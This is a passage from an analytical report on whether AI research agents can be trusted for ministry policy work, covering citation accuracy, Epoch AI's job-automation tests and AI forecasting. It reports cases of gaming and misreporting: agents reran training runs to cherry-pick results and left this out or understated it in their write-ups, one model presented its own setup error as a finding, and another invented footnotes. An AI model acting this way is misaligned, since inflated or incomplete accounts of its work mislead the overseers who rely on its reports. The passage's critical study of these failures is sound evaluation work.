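They wrote a small program, urlhealth, that applies this test to any link and reports whether the page is live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or of unknown status. They gave it to three models as a tool so each could check its own links and replace the bad ones before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

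Those final figures are a little too good. The paper also reports that 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links and 0.5 percent of Gemini's were probably invented, and because invented links count as dead, the share of dead links must be at least that high. The improvement is still large, though part of it may come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main experiment. The status of another 10 to 20 percent of links stayed unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but a check with a real browser found that 89 percent of a sample of these were accessible or merely blocked. The method also needs a competent model. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

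The ministry can get rid of most dead links this way with little effort, but live links to pages that don't support the claim will remain.

### Links that work and claims that fail

That turned out to be the larger problem. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research queries. Software split each report into claim-citation pairs, fetched the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

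For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of the pairs passed the factual check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 76.8 percent. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7 percent of its pages were relevant, yet only 47.7 percent of its pairs passed. A reader who clicked on a few citations in such a report and saw real pages on the right subject would greatly overestimate its factual accuracy.

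The researchers then varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make. This table gives the percentage of pairs that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. More searching can improve coverage, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a ministry that asks for a more thorough report may get one with fewer gaps but a larger share of bad citations.

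Two features of the design make the failure rates look worse than they are. A pair failed if the page contradicted the claim, but also if the page didn't mention it or the judge was uncertain. And when a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the model had not meant it to cover. A longer report may also attempt harder claims. I would not rely much on the exact percentages, but these features seem unlikely to fully explain such a steep fall with depth.

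The August study by Hirsch and colleagues helps explain where the support gets lost. It examined three open-source research systems that divide the work between several agents. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch's team sampled sentences from each agent and used GPT-5 mini to compare them with what that agent had received, which showed whether the agent had introduced an error or inherited it. On 50 sentences, the method's verdict matched that of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

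Agents that condensed one document at a time had error rates between 0.9 and 6.4 percent in two of the systems and 14.9 percent in the third, which ran on a small model. When the searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q summarized all the results of a query together, its error rate was 62 percent. Merging sources seems to be the step most likely to introduce errors, and deeper research involves more merging.

The cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the claims that needed a citation in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit's. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of AI-Q's errors. About 70 percent of these were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source listed in the notes, and the rest were claims that the orchestrator's material did not support. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's own internal notes, so an outside reader could not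 work out the correct source.

The researchers tried two fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the notes from AI-Q's researcher with raw snippets from the sources, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported claims from 64.5 to just under 70 percent on a set of 50 questions, without lowering report quality. The standard errors are around four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even if the gain is real, almost a third of the claims still lack support.

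### Unsupported does not mean false

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to check 900 reports from nine commercial systems, collected mostly in August and September 2025. The agent searched the web for evidence on each checkable statement, whether or not the report cited a source for it, and labelled the statement right, wrong or unknown. It labelled 59 percent of statements from Perplexity's system right, the lowest share, and 82 percent from Manus, the highest. Wrong statements were much rarer, at about 4 to 15 percent, and every system had more unknown statements than wrong ones. The agent agreed with human experts on 73 percent of 80 statements, so the figures are approximate.

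One model family appears in both this study and the one from May. In May, about 48 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim-citation pairs failed the factual check, while Wang and colleagues found about 11 percent of its statements to be wrong and another 29 percent unknown. The products and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many bad citations are attached to claims that are true, or at least not known to be false. If so, the official's problem is mainly the extra work. If 40 of a report's 100 citations don't support their claims, somebody has to research those 40 claims again to find out which are wrong.

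A report can be relatively accurate and still have almost no usable citations. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents. Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best factuality score (58.15) but scored only 4.78 for citation integrity because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. For the ministry, such a report would be more accurate than the other agents' reports but harder to check.

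Perplexity's benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), has 100 tasks based on real requests from its users, with about 39 expert-reviewed criteria for each task. About five of these concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary documents. Seven systems scored between 42.1 and 64.6 percent on the citation criteria, and Perplexity's system came first. That ranking warrants caution because Perplexity built the benchmark, although it drew the tasks from requests that had left its own users dissatisfied and sent a task back for revision if its own system scored above 90 percent. Both choices should have put its system at a disadvantage.

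The choice of grader matters more. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5 percent overall when Gemini 3 Pro graded the reports, 75.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 percent with GPT-5.2. The top four systems ranked in the same order with all three graders, but a ministry shouldn't treat any of these percentages as the chance that a citation is good.

### What newer models change

The leading models in all of these studies are out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists model releases that show how quickly this happened. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 followed by September. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and four newer Opus models followed by September. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The ten products in the April study ran on even older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

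Newer models score higher on *DRACO*, but it is hard to know by how much. A public table kept by Steel.dev lists a score of 86.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's own test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent with that grader, but 58.8 percent in another company's test with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the grader. In Anthropic's tests, scores rose from 77.7 percent for Opus 4.7 to 86.4 percent for Mythos 5, so there probably was progress, but these scores are for whole reports, and citations are a small part of them. Anthropic also states that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but does not mention citations in particular.

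The clearest late-2026 evidence on fabrication comes from the Thai leaderboard dated 13 November. Working from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Two small open-weight models did much worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53 percent of the sections it cited, and Nemotron 3 Nano invented 44 percent. These rates matter to a ministry that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep documents confidential.

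This is a remarkable result for the best models, but statutes are a favorable case. The statute book is a finite list, and other texts refer to the same sections repeatedly, so few sections appear only once in a model's training data. An obscure policy paper is much more likely to appear there only once.

Choosing the right source remained difficult. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how well the sections of law the models cited matched those the court had relied on, using a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. With search, the proprietary models scored between 0.46 and 0.66. When the researchers supplied the court's sections, the same models scored between 0.86 and 0.92. The best models almost never cite a law that doesn't exist, but they often miss sections the court relied on or cite ones it didn't.

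### False references in official reports

The case closest to AI governance is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the government published on 10 April 2026 and withdrew on 26 April because it contained fictitious references. The government formalized the withdrawal in June with a notice in the government gazette. Someone could have found the problem before publication by looking up each title. The withdrawal covered the whole draft, including any sound proposals.

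In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review of the country's system of penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the references and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. It kept the findings and recommendations, which it said were unaffected.

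In May 2025, the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven studies cited in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health did not exist, and that the report misdescribed the findings of some real studies. The White House blamed "formatting issues", issued a corrected version and said the substance still stood.

### What a false reference implies

This defence may be right about the conclusions, since a claim can be true even if its reference is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, for example, invented more links than any other product in the April study, yet it had the second-highest share of confirmed statements in *DeepResearchEval*.

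But if the argument is just as strong without a reference, as the defence implies, the reference was never part of the evidence, and readers are entitled to ask what was. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte's corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. Searching for sources after reaching a conclusion can also easily produce the fourth failure, since an author who wants support for a claim can usually find some.

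A fabricated reference is stronger evidence about how people made the report. Suppose 90 percent of reports come from teams that open every source, and 1 in 1,000 of their citations is still fabricated. The other 10 percent come from teams that check nothing, and 5 percent of their citations are fabricated. These numbers are hypothetical, but 5 percent is within the range that Rao and colleagues measured for links. If a reader finds at least one fabrication in a report with 60 references, the probability that nobody checked it rises from 10 percent to about 65 percent. If the reader finds at least two, it rises to about 98 percent.

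In an unchecked report, invented references are probably a smaller problem than real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. Wherever researchers have measured both, unsupported citations have been far more common, and they are harder to spot because the sources exist. An official can replace a bad reference for a definition in a few minutes, but if a recommendation depends on a badly cited claim, the official has to establish that claim from scratch.

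## Policy analysis and strategic judgement

The ministry's report on outside testing could recommend the wrong policy even if an official made sure that every citation supported its claim. Turning sound evidence into good advice takes four abilities, and researchers have tested some of them in language models much more than others.

An analyst has to know the rules, such as which duties the EU's AI Act already places on developers, and read policy reports correctly, which includes distinguishing a report's findings from its writers' suspicions. The analyst also has to weigh options, for example by comparing the likely effects of a testing law with those of a voluntary scheme and deciding which drawbacks to accept. Finally, someone has to choose which questions and findings matter. If developers would test their models anyway to satisfy American customers, a British testing law might change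 little, and the ministry should perhaps ask who gets to see the results.

In people, these abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a hard exam on AI law has usually spent months reading difficult documents, so an employer can reasonably guess that this person will cope with the next one. A language model may pass because its training text included the law, several textbooks on it and many practice questions, in which case the same score is much weaker evidence of its other abilities.

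### Exams in AI governance

In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), Witherspoon, Aye and Hao gave ten models the official sample exams of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies people in privacy law and AI governance. The models answered from memory, and several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored above the passing standard for human candidates.

A typical question of this kind might describe a company that uses AI to filter job applications and ask how the EU's AI Act classifies the system. The answer is "high-risk", and a model trained on the text of the Act can pick it from the options. The person who wrote the question has already chosen the relevant facts and made sure that one answer is right.

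The ministry's analyst has nobody to find the relevant material for the model. The Thai study showed that, even in law, models do much worse when they have to find the relevant sections themselves. An exam in AI governance mostly tests what a model can do once somebody has found them. A pass is still useful information, because a model that failed would be a poor choice for explaining the law to an official.

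### Reading a policy report

RAND's benchmark tests the second ability. Baseline systems correctly graded 48 to 54 percent of its claims about policy reports. Abdurahaman and colleagues chose six categories instead of true or false so that they could see how systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferred reasoning and conflicting opinions.

An invented passage makes these differences clearer. Suppose a report states that nine of the 12 outside testers interviewed had less than three weeks with a model, that several testers thought this too short, and that two developers disagreed. Here are five claims someone might make about it:

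- "Nine of the 12 testers had less than three weeks" is what the report states.
- "Most of the testers had less than a month" is an inference, and a sound one.
- "Nine of the 12 testers had less than two weeks" is partly inaccurate.
- "Three weeks is too short" is an opinion on which the report's sources conflict.
- "Testers missed dangerous abilities because they ran out of time" is unsupported, however plausible it sounds.

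A ministry could make a serious mistake by treating the last claim as a finding, but mislabelling the second claim as a direct statement would do no harm. Overall accuracy counts each as one error, so a score of about 50 percent doesn't mean that the systems misunderstood half of what they read. That score is well above the 17 percent expected from random guessing if the six categories were equally common, but it is far too low for an official to accept a system's classification of a claim without checking the report.

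Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried to have AI systems write the benchmark's claims, but the systems struggled to produce good complex claims and needed substantial help from the researchers. Writing a good claim requires knowing how a careful reader might go wrong, so this failure supports the same conclusion as the low scores.

The benchmark probably understates what a well-designed system can do now. The researchers suggest trying newer reasoning models and better ways of supplying the text, and GPT-5.2 did well on the narrower task of labelling passages from company documents. But each claim in the benchmark concerns a single report. Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend adding claims that span several documents. Combining documents is closer to what the ministry needs, and it is the step where research agents introduced the most errors.

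### Weighing options

An analyst who has read everything correctly may still have no idea what to recommend. Suppose a testing law would cost $C$ a year in delayed releases and would lower the yearly chance of a serious incident by $\Delta p$. If money were all that mattered, the law would be worth having when the harm from an incident, $L$, satisfies

$$L > \frac{C}{\Delta p}.$$

If the law costs £200 million a year and cuts the chance of an incident from 2 to 1 percent, it is worth its cost if an incident would cause more than £20 billion in losses. If the chance falls only to 1.8 percent, the threshold is £100 billion. The analyst might find a decent estimate of the cost, $C$, in the literature, but not a reliable estimate of the fall in probability, $\Delta p$, which requires forecasting. The loss from an incident, $L$, depends partly on how the ministry values lives and public trust.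 Two analysts who agree about every document could therefore recommend opposite policies, and a test of reading cannot show which of them has better judgement.

Simulations are attractive tests of this ability because they produce an outcome. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and early choices limit later ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at base difficulty, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra winning 98 percent. At the highest difficulty, Astra won 17 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

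The game is almost a decade old, so the models' training data probably included a lot of advice about it. Epoch's researchers therefore tried the sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, so its wins did not depend only on what people had written about the first game.

This is good evidence that models can plan over a long series of choices. But a game has a fixed goal and fixed legal moves, and the player soon finds out whether a plan worked. The ministry has to decide what it is trying to achieve, can invent new options, and may never learn whether it chose well.

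Simulations of international crises resemble policy work more closely, but there is no agreed way to score them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models act as the governments of invented countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are long out of date, but the scoring problem remains. A researcher can count threats and attacks, but whether a particular threat was a mistake depends on what the other side would have done without it. In a simulation, the researcher's assumptions or another model determine what the other side would have done.

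### A researcher tries to hand over his job

Epoch's work is a better test for the ministry's purposes. Its staff choose questions, collect and analyse data on AI, judge which findings deserve attention, and write them up for readers who include policymakers, though they don't usually recommend laws.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do three parts of his job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and asked whether he would use the result. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is his informal account.

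For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild the web page for an economic model of automation with more than 40 adjustable parameters. It quickly made a page that worked, but many of the page's predictions differed vastly from the real model's, and it lacked some features, including one for comparing different settings. Someone who tried the page without knowing the right answers might have been impressed.

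The second task was an article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the topic, the survey questions and all the results, so the model did not have to come up with the idea. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions. Its explanation for why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test was that they had paid the field less attention and so had weaker mental models of it, but Ho could find no justification for this in the data. He gave the model two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in total, which fixed some problems but introduced others. In the end he thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

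A ministry should worry about errors like this invented explanation. The model had a result and supplied a cause that sounded right, so a reader who wanted to know why the forecasters were wrong would have gotten only a guess. The explanation contains no false figures or bad citations.

The third task, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter service and Epoch's website. Claude, using a browser, struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

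Ho thought an agent had about a 10 percent chance of managing the first task by the end of 2026, 5 percent for the article (with two rounds of comments) and 10 percent for the copying. He expected the chance for each task to reach 50 percent at different points between late 2027 and early 2029. He also warned against concluding that he would lose his job then. For example, if models learn to write good interview questions for Epoch's podcast, the difficult part becomes understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups.

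### Eleven tasks and a rubric

In October, Epoch ran a larger and more careful test. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

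Epoch graded the models' work with a rubric of requirements that it would also expect an employee's work to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

The models may have met the easier requirements, as Hong and colleagues point out, so a score of 65 percent does not mean they are two-thirds of the way to producing an acceptable briefing. Suppose the ministry grades a briefing on 20 points and the model meets 13, including using the right template, labelling its charts and covering the main laws. If the seven it misses include "the recommendation follows from the evidence", no manager would accept the briefing.

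Pass rates for whole tasks can also be much lower than average scores, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. Long reports are rarely free of errors for the same reason. This table gives the chance of meeting all 20 requirements when each is independent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

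The number 20 is only an illustration, and real failures are correlated, but the pattern helps explain why an organization may see steady improvement without being able to hand over any tasks, and then become able to hand over several within a short time.

Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. Removing the task made the test harder, so the scores reflect work that models can't yet do reliably and leave out at least one job that they can. Models were also fairly good at coding and data analysis, although open-weight models struggled even with these.

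The models did worse when the instructions left more to their judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still put so much information in its chart that it communicated little. Epoch's designer made a simple one. The ministry faces a larger version of this problem when it decides what to leave out of a briefing.

### When a mistake becomes a finding

The most instructive failure came from a research design task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It had to limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could produce while working on an answer. It set the limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

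Suppose the models would have answered 80 percent of the questions correctly if every run had finished, but a random 22 percent of runs were cut off. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong gives a measured accuracy of $0.78 \times 0.80 \approx 62$ percent, which is 18 points too low. In practice, models that write longer reasoning would hit the limit more often, so the error could also rank the models incorrectly.

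None of the checks discussed so far would catch this mistake, because the report could still count the unfinished runs correctly, cite its own data accurately and leave nothing out. A reader would have to wonder why so many answers are missing and go back to the settings. Human researchers make this mistake too, but experienced ones tend to be suspicious of a surprising result and check the setup before reporting it.

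A ministry could easily have the same problem without running any experiments. For example, if an online survey of outside testers timed out for a fifth of them, an agent might report that a fifth had no concerns.

In another of Epoch's evaluations, agents reported results that they had reason to distrust. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the published method's improvement, or 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not help.

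Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents' working notes show that they recognized the problem. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

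Matching a published success is a high standard, since most research ideas fail and most human researchers would probably not have found this one either. The misleading write-ups are more worrying for policy work, because Epoch's researchers could rerun the numbers and discover that the improvement was not real, whereas there is no comparable way to check whether an agent has oversold an argument for a testing law.

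### The November update

Epoch repeated its workplace test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the employee standard. This time the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities were far apart, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65 percent.

In data center research, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, but not of an employee. That work largely involves finding and piecing together facts about particular sites, so the result is consistent with the better results for search and extraction elsewhere. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for anyone who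 plans to have a model check the work.

Ho's low probabilities for the end of 2026 look sensible so far. The November tasks were not identical to his, and the models had no rounds of feedback, so an article written with 40 comments from an editor might now be good enough. But a high average can hide the lack of something essential in every piece of work, as the score of 82 percent with no task passed shows.

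Epoch is only one organization, and its standards are high, so a busy ministry might accept a report that Epoch would send back. The test also measures whether a model can replace an employee who gets no help, and few new employees work that way. A model at 65 percent could still save time. In the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison, the AI-assisted review needed more revision but took fewer hours overall. A ministry would save time only if a person could find and fix the faults faster than they could write the piece, and Ho's experience with the article suggests that many small faults can be worse than one large one.

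### Why benchmark scores promise too much

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models of November, had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table lists the models' index scores alongside their average scores on Epoch's own work.

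| Model | Test round | Capabilities index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, Astra gained about five points on the index between them but did not improve on Epoch's work. Four models and a handful of tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but a ministry choosing between the November models by benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer the one that did much better on the tasks.

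Hong and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps. Many benchmarks measure progress over earlier AI systems, not performance relative to people. They also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on these benchmarks.

Ho began his experiment with a more elaborate benchmark in mind, OpenAI's GDPval. Hundreds of experts helped prepare its realistic tasks, which come from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet AI's economic effects remained modest. Ho concludes that even a carefully made benchmark leaves out the messiness of real jobs. That is probably part of the explanation, but modest economic effects alone don't prove it, because organizations can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

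The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this trouble by measuring whether a paying client would accept the finished product. It uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare each result with a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may be due to better software around the models, which changed at the same time. None of these projects resembles advice on a testing law, but the results show that the share of acceptable work can grow fast while still being small.

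### Can AI do strategy?

Scholars of business strategy disagree about whether the remaining failures are temporary. The journal *Strategy Science* published opposing answers in 2024, which differ mostly on the fourth ability, seeing what matters before the evidence makes it obvious.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that AI predicts from existing data, while people can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then test it. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, most attempts had ended in crashes or failed machines, and anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted more failure. The Wright brothers instead worked out what a flying machine would need, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and control, and ran experiments to get the data they lacked.

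The argument applies to AI governance. A language model that summarizes the record on mandatory testing of frontier models will correctly report that there is very little evidence that such testing works. An analyst with a theory of how testing could reveal dangers might respond by designing a trial. Casper and colleagues take this kind of approach when they argue that early regulation should bring evidence to light.

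Some of Epoch's results fit Felin and Holweg's account. Models reused existing ideas in the November test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain in the training experiment seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Other results fit it poorly. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Even models that had probably seen the published training method during their own training failed to match its results. If the main obstacle were a lack of original theories, giving a model the theory should have helped more. A good part of the difficulty seems to lie in careful execution, a kind of skill that developers have been improving quickly.

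Their argument also depends on what a model can learn from training. When developers reward a model for results that a program can verify, the model can discover a successful approach that nobody has written down. This weakens the general claim that AI can only look backward. Such training helps less with strategy, because no program can verify within a few minutes whether a country chose the right AI policy.

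Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim are more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. Using material from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, they found that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. They expect AI to make strategic analysis faster and to let firms consider many more options. The models they tested are now old, so current ones would presumably do better on the same tasks.

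This is evidence for the third ability, weighing options, and it is more direct than an exam or a card game. But agreeing with investors is a modest achievement if investors are poor at picking winners, and nobody tested the models' plans by founding companies on them. The ratings therefore depend on how good a plan looks to an experienced reader. The model-written version of Ho's article about forecasting also looked acceptable on the surface, but he could see what was wrong with it because he knew the data and had already written the article himself. An investor reading a plan for a company that doesn't exist has much less to compare it with.

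## Forecasting events by judgement

Readers can eventually check a forecast against what happened. No statistical model covers the ministry's questions about delayed releases, withdrawn models and serious incidents, so somebody has to weigh the evidence and estimate a probability, which is called judgmental forecasting.

Credentials are a poor guide to who forecasts well. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock and others later ran tournaments that scored thousands of people on their forecasts of real events. The most accurate became known as superforecasters, and they are now the usual standard for judging AI forecasts.

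### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

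Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if an event's true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ scores $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$ on average. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when $p = q$. An analyst who believes a bill has an 80 percent chance of passing expects a score of 0.16 from forecasting 80 percent and 0.20 from forecasting 100 percent.

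A good score requires two different skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 AI bills pass. A forecaster who says 30 percent for every bill is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but is no help to anyone who wants to know which bills will pass. Another forecaster gives 20 of the bills a 70 percent chance, and 14 of them pass. The other 80 get a 20 percent chance, and 16 of them pass. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17. In general,

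$$\text{BS} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution},$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened. The first term depends only on the questions, so a low score may just mean that the questions were easy.

Luck also matters a lot. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who is truly better than a prediction market by 0.02 needs about 350 resolved yes/no questions for an 80 percent chance of showing it, and about four times as many if the edge is 0.01. Few comparisons between models and people are that large.

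### How models caught up

In 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecast of 50 percent on every question in a live tournament, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary of the early research. In 2024, the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. But superforecasters still clearly outperformed the best models on ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks only about events that haven't happened yet, scoring 0.096 to the models' 0.122 or so (lower is better).

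The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported a smaller gap in 2025. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the institute announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names a system from the company Cassi AI as the best model, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is weaker than it sounds, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish equal accuracy. If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise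 by chance about 14 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out equality. A table the institute published that month still had the superforecasters' median forecast in the top row.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison. Its tournaments set a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, programs that use language models to forecast without human help. Metaculus chooses the bot team based on results from separate questions and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The professionals get three days for each question and can discuss it, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half.

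The head-to-head score is $100 \times \ln(p_{\text{bots}}/p_{\text{pros}})$, where each $p$ is the probability the team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave the outcome 49 percent and the professionals 60 percent. These are the average scores in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
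| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The apparent decline up to mid-2025 may be noise, but the improvement since then is large. In the summer season, whose results came out on 1 December, the professionals' lead was far too small to be statistically significant, and it might easily reverse or widen again. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* give a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions.

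The best individual people are still ahead of the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a public contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but still compares such results to exhibition matches.

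These bots do more than a chatbot does when an official asks it for a probability. Most of the leaders search several news sources, run several models and combine the answers. In the spring, the best bot that used a single model with one standard prompt ran GPT-5.1 and came 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. Adding more bots doesn't close the gap, partly because similar models make similar mistakes. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots still scored −12.08.

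### Old human forecasts and copied prices

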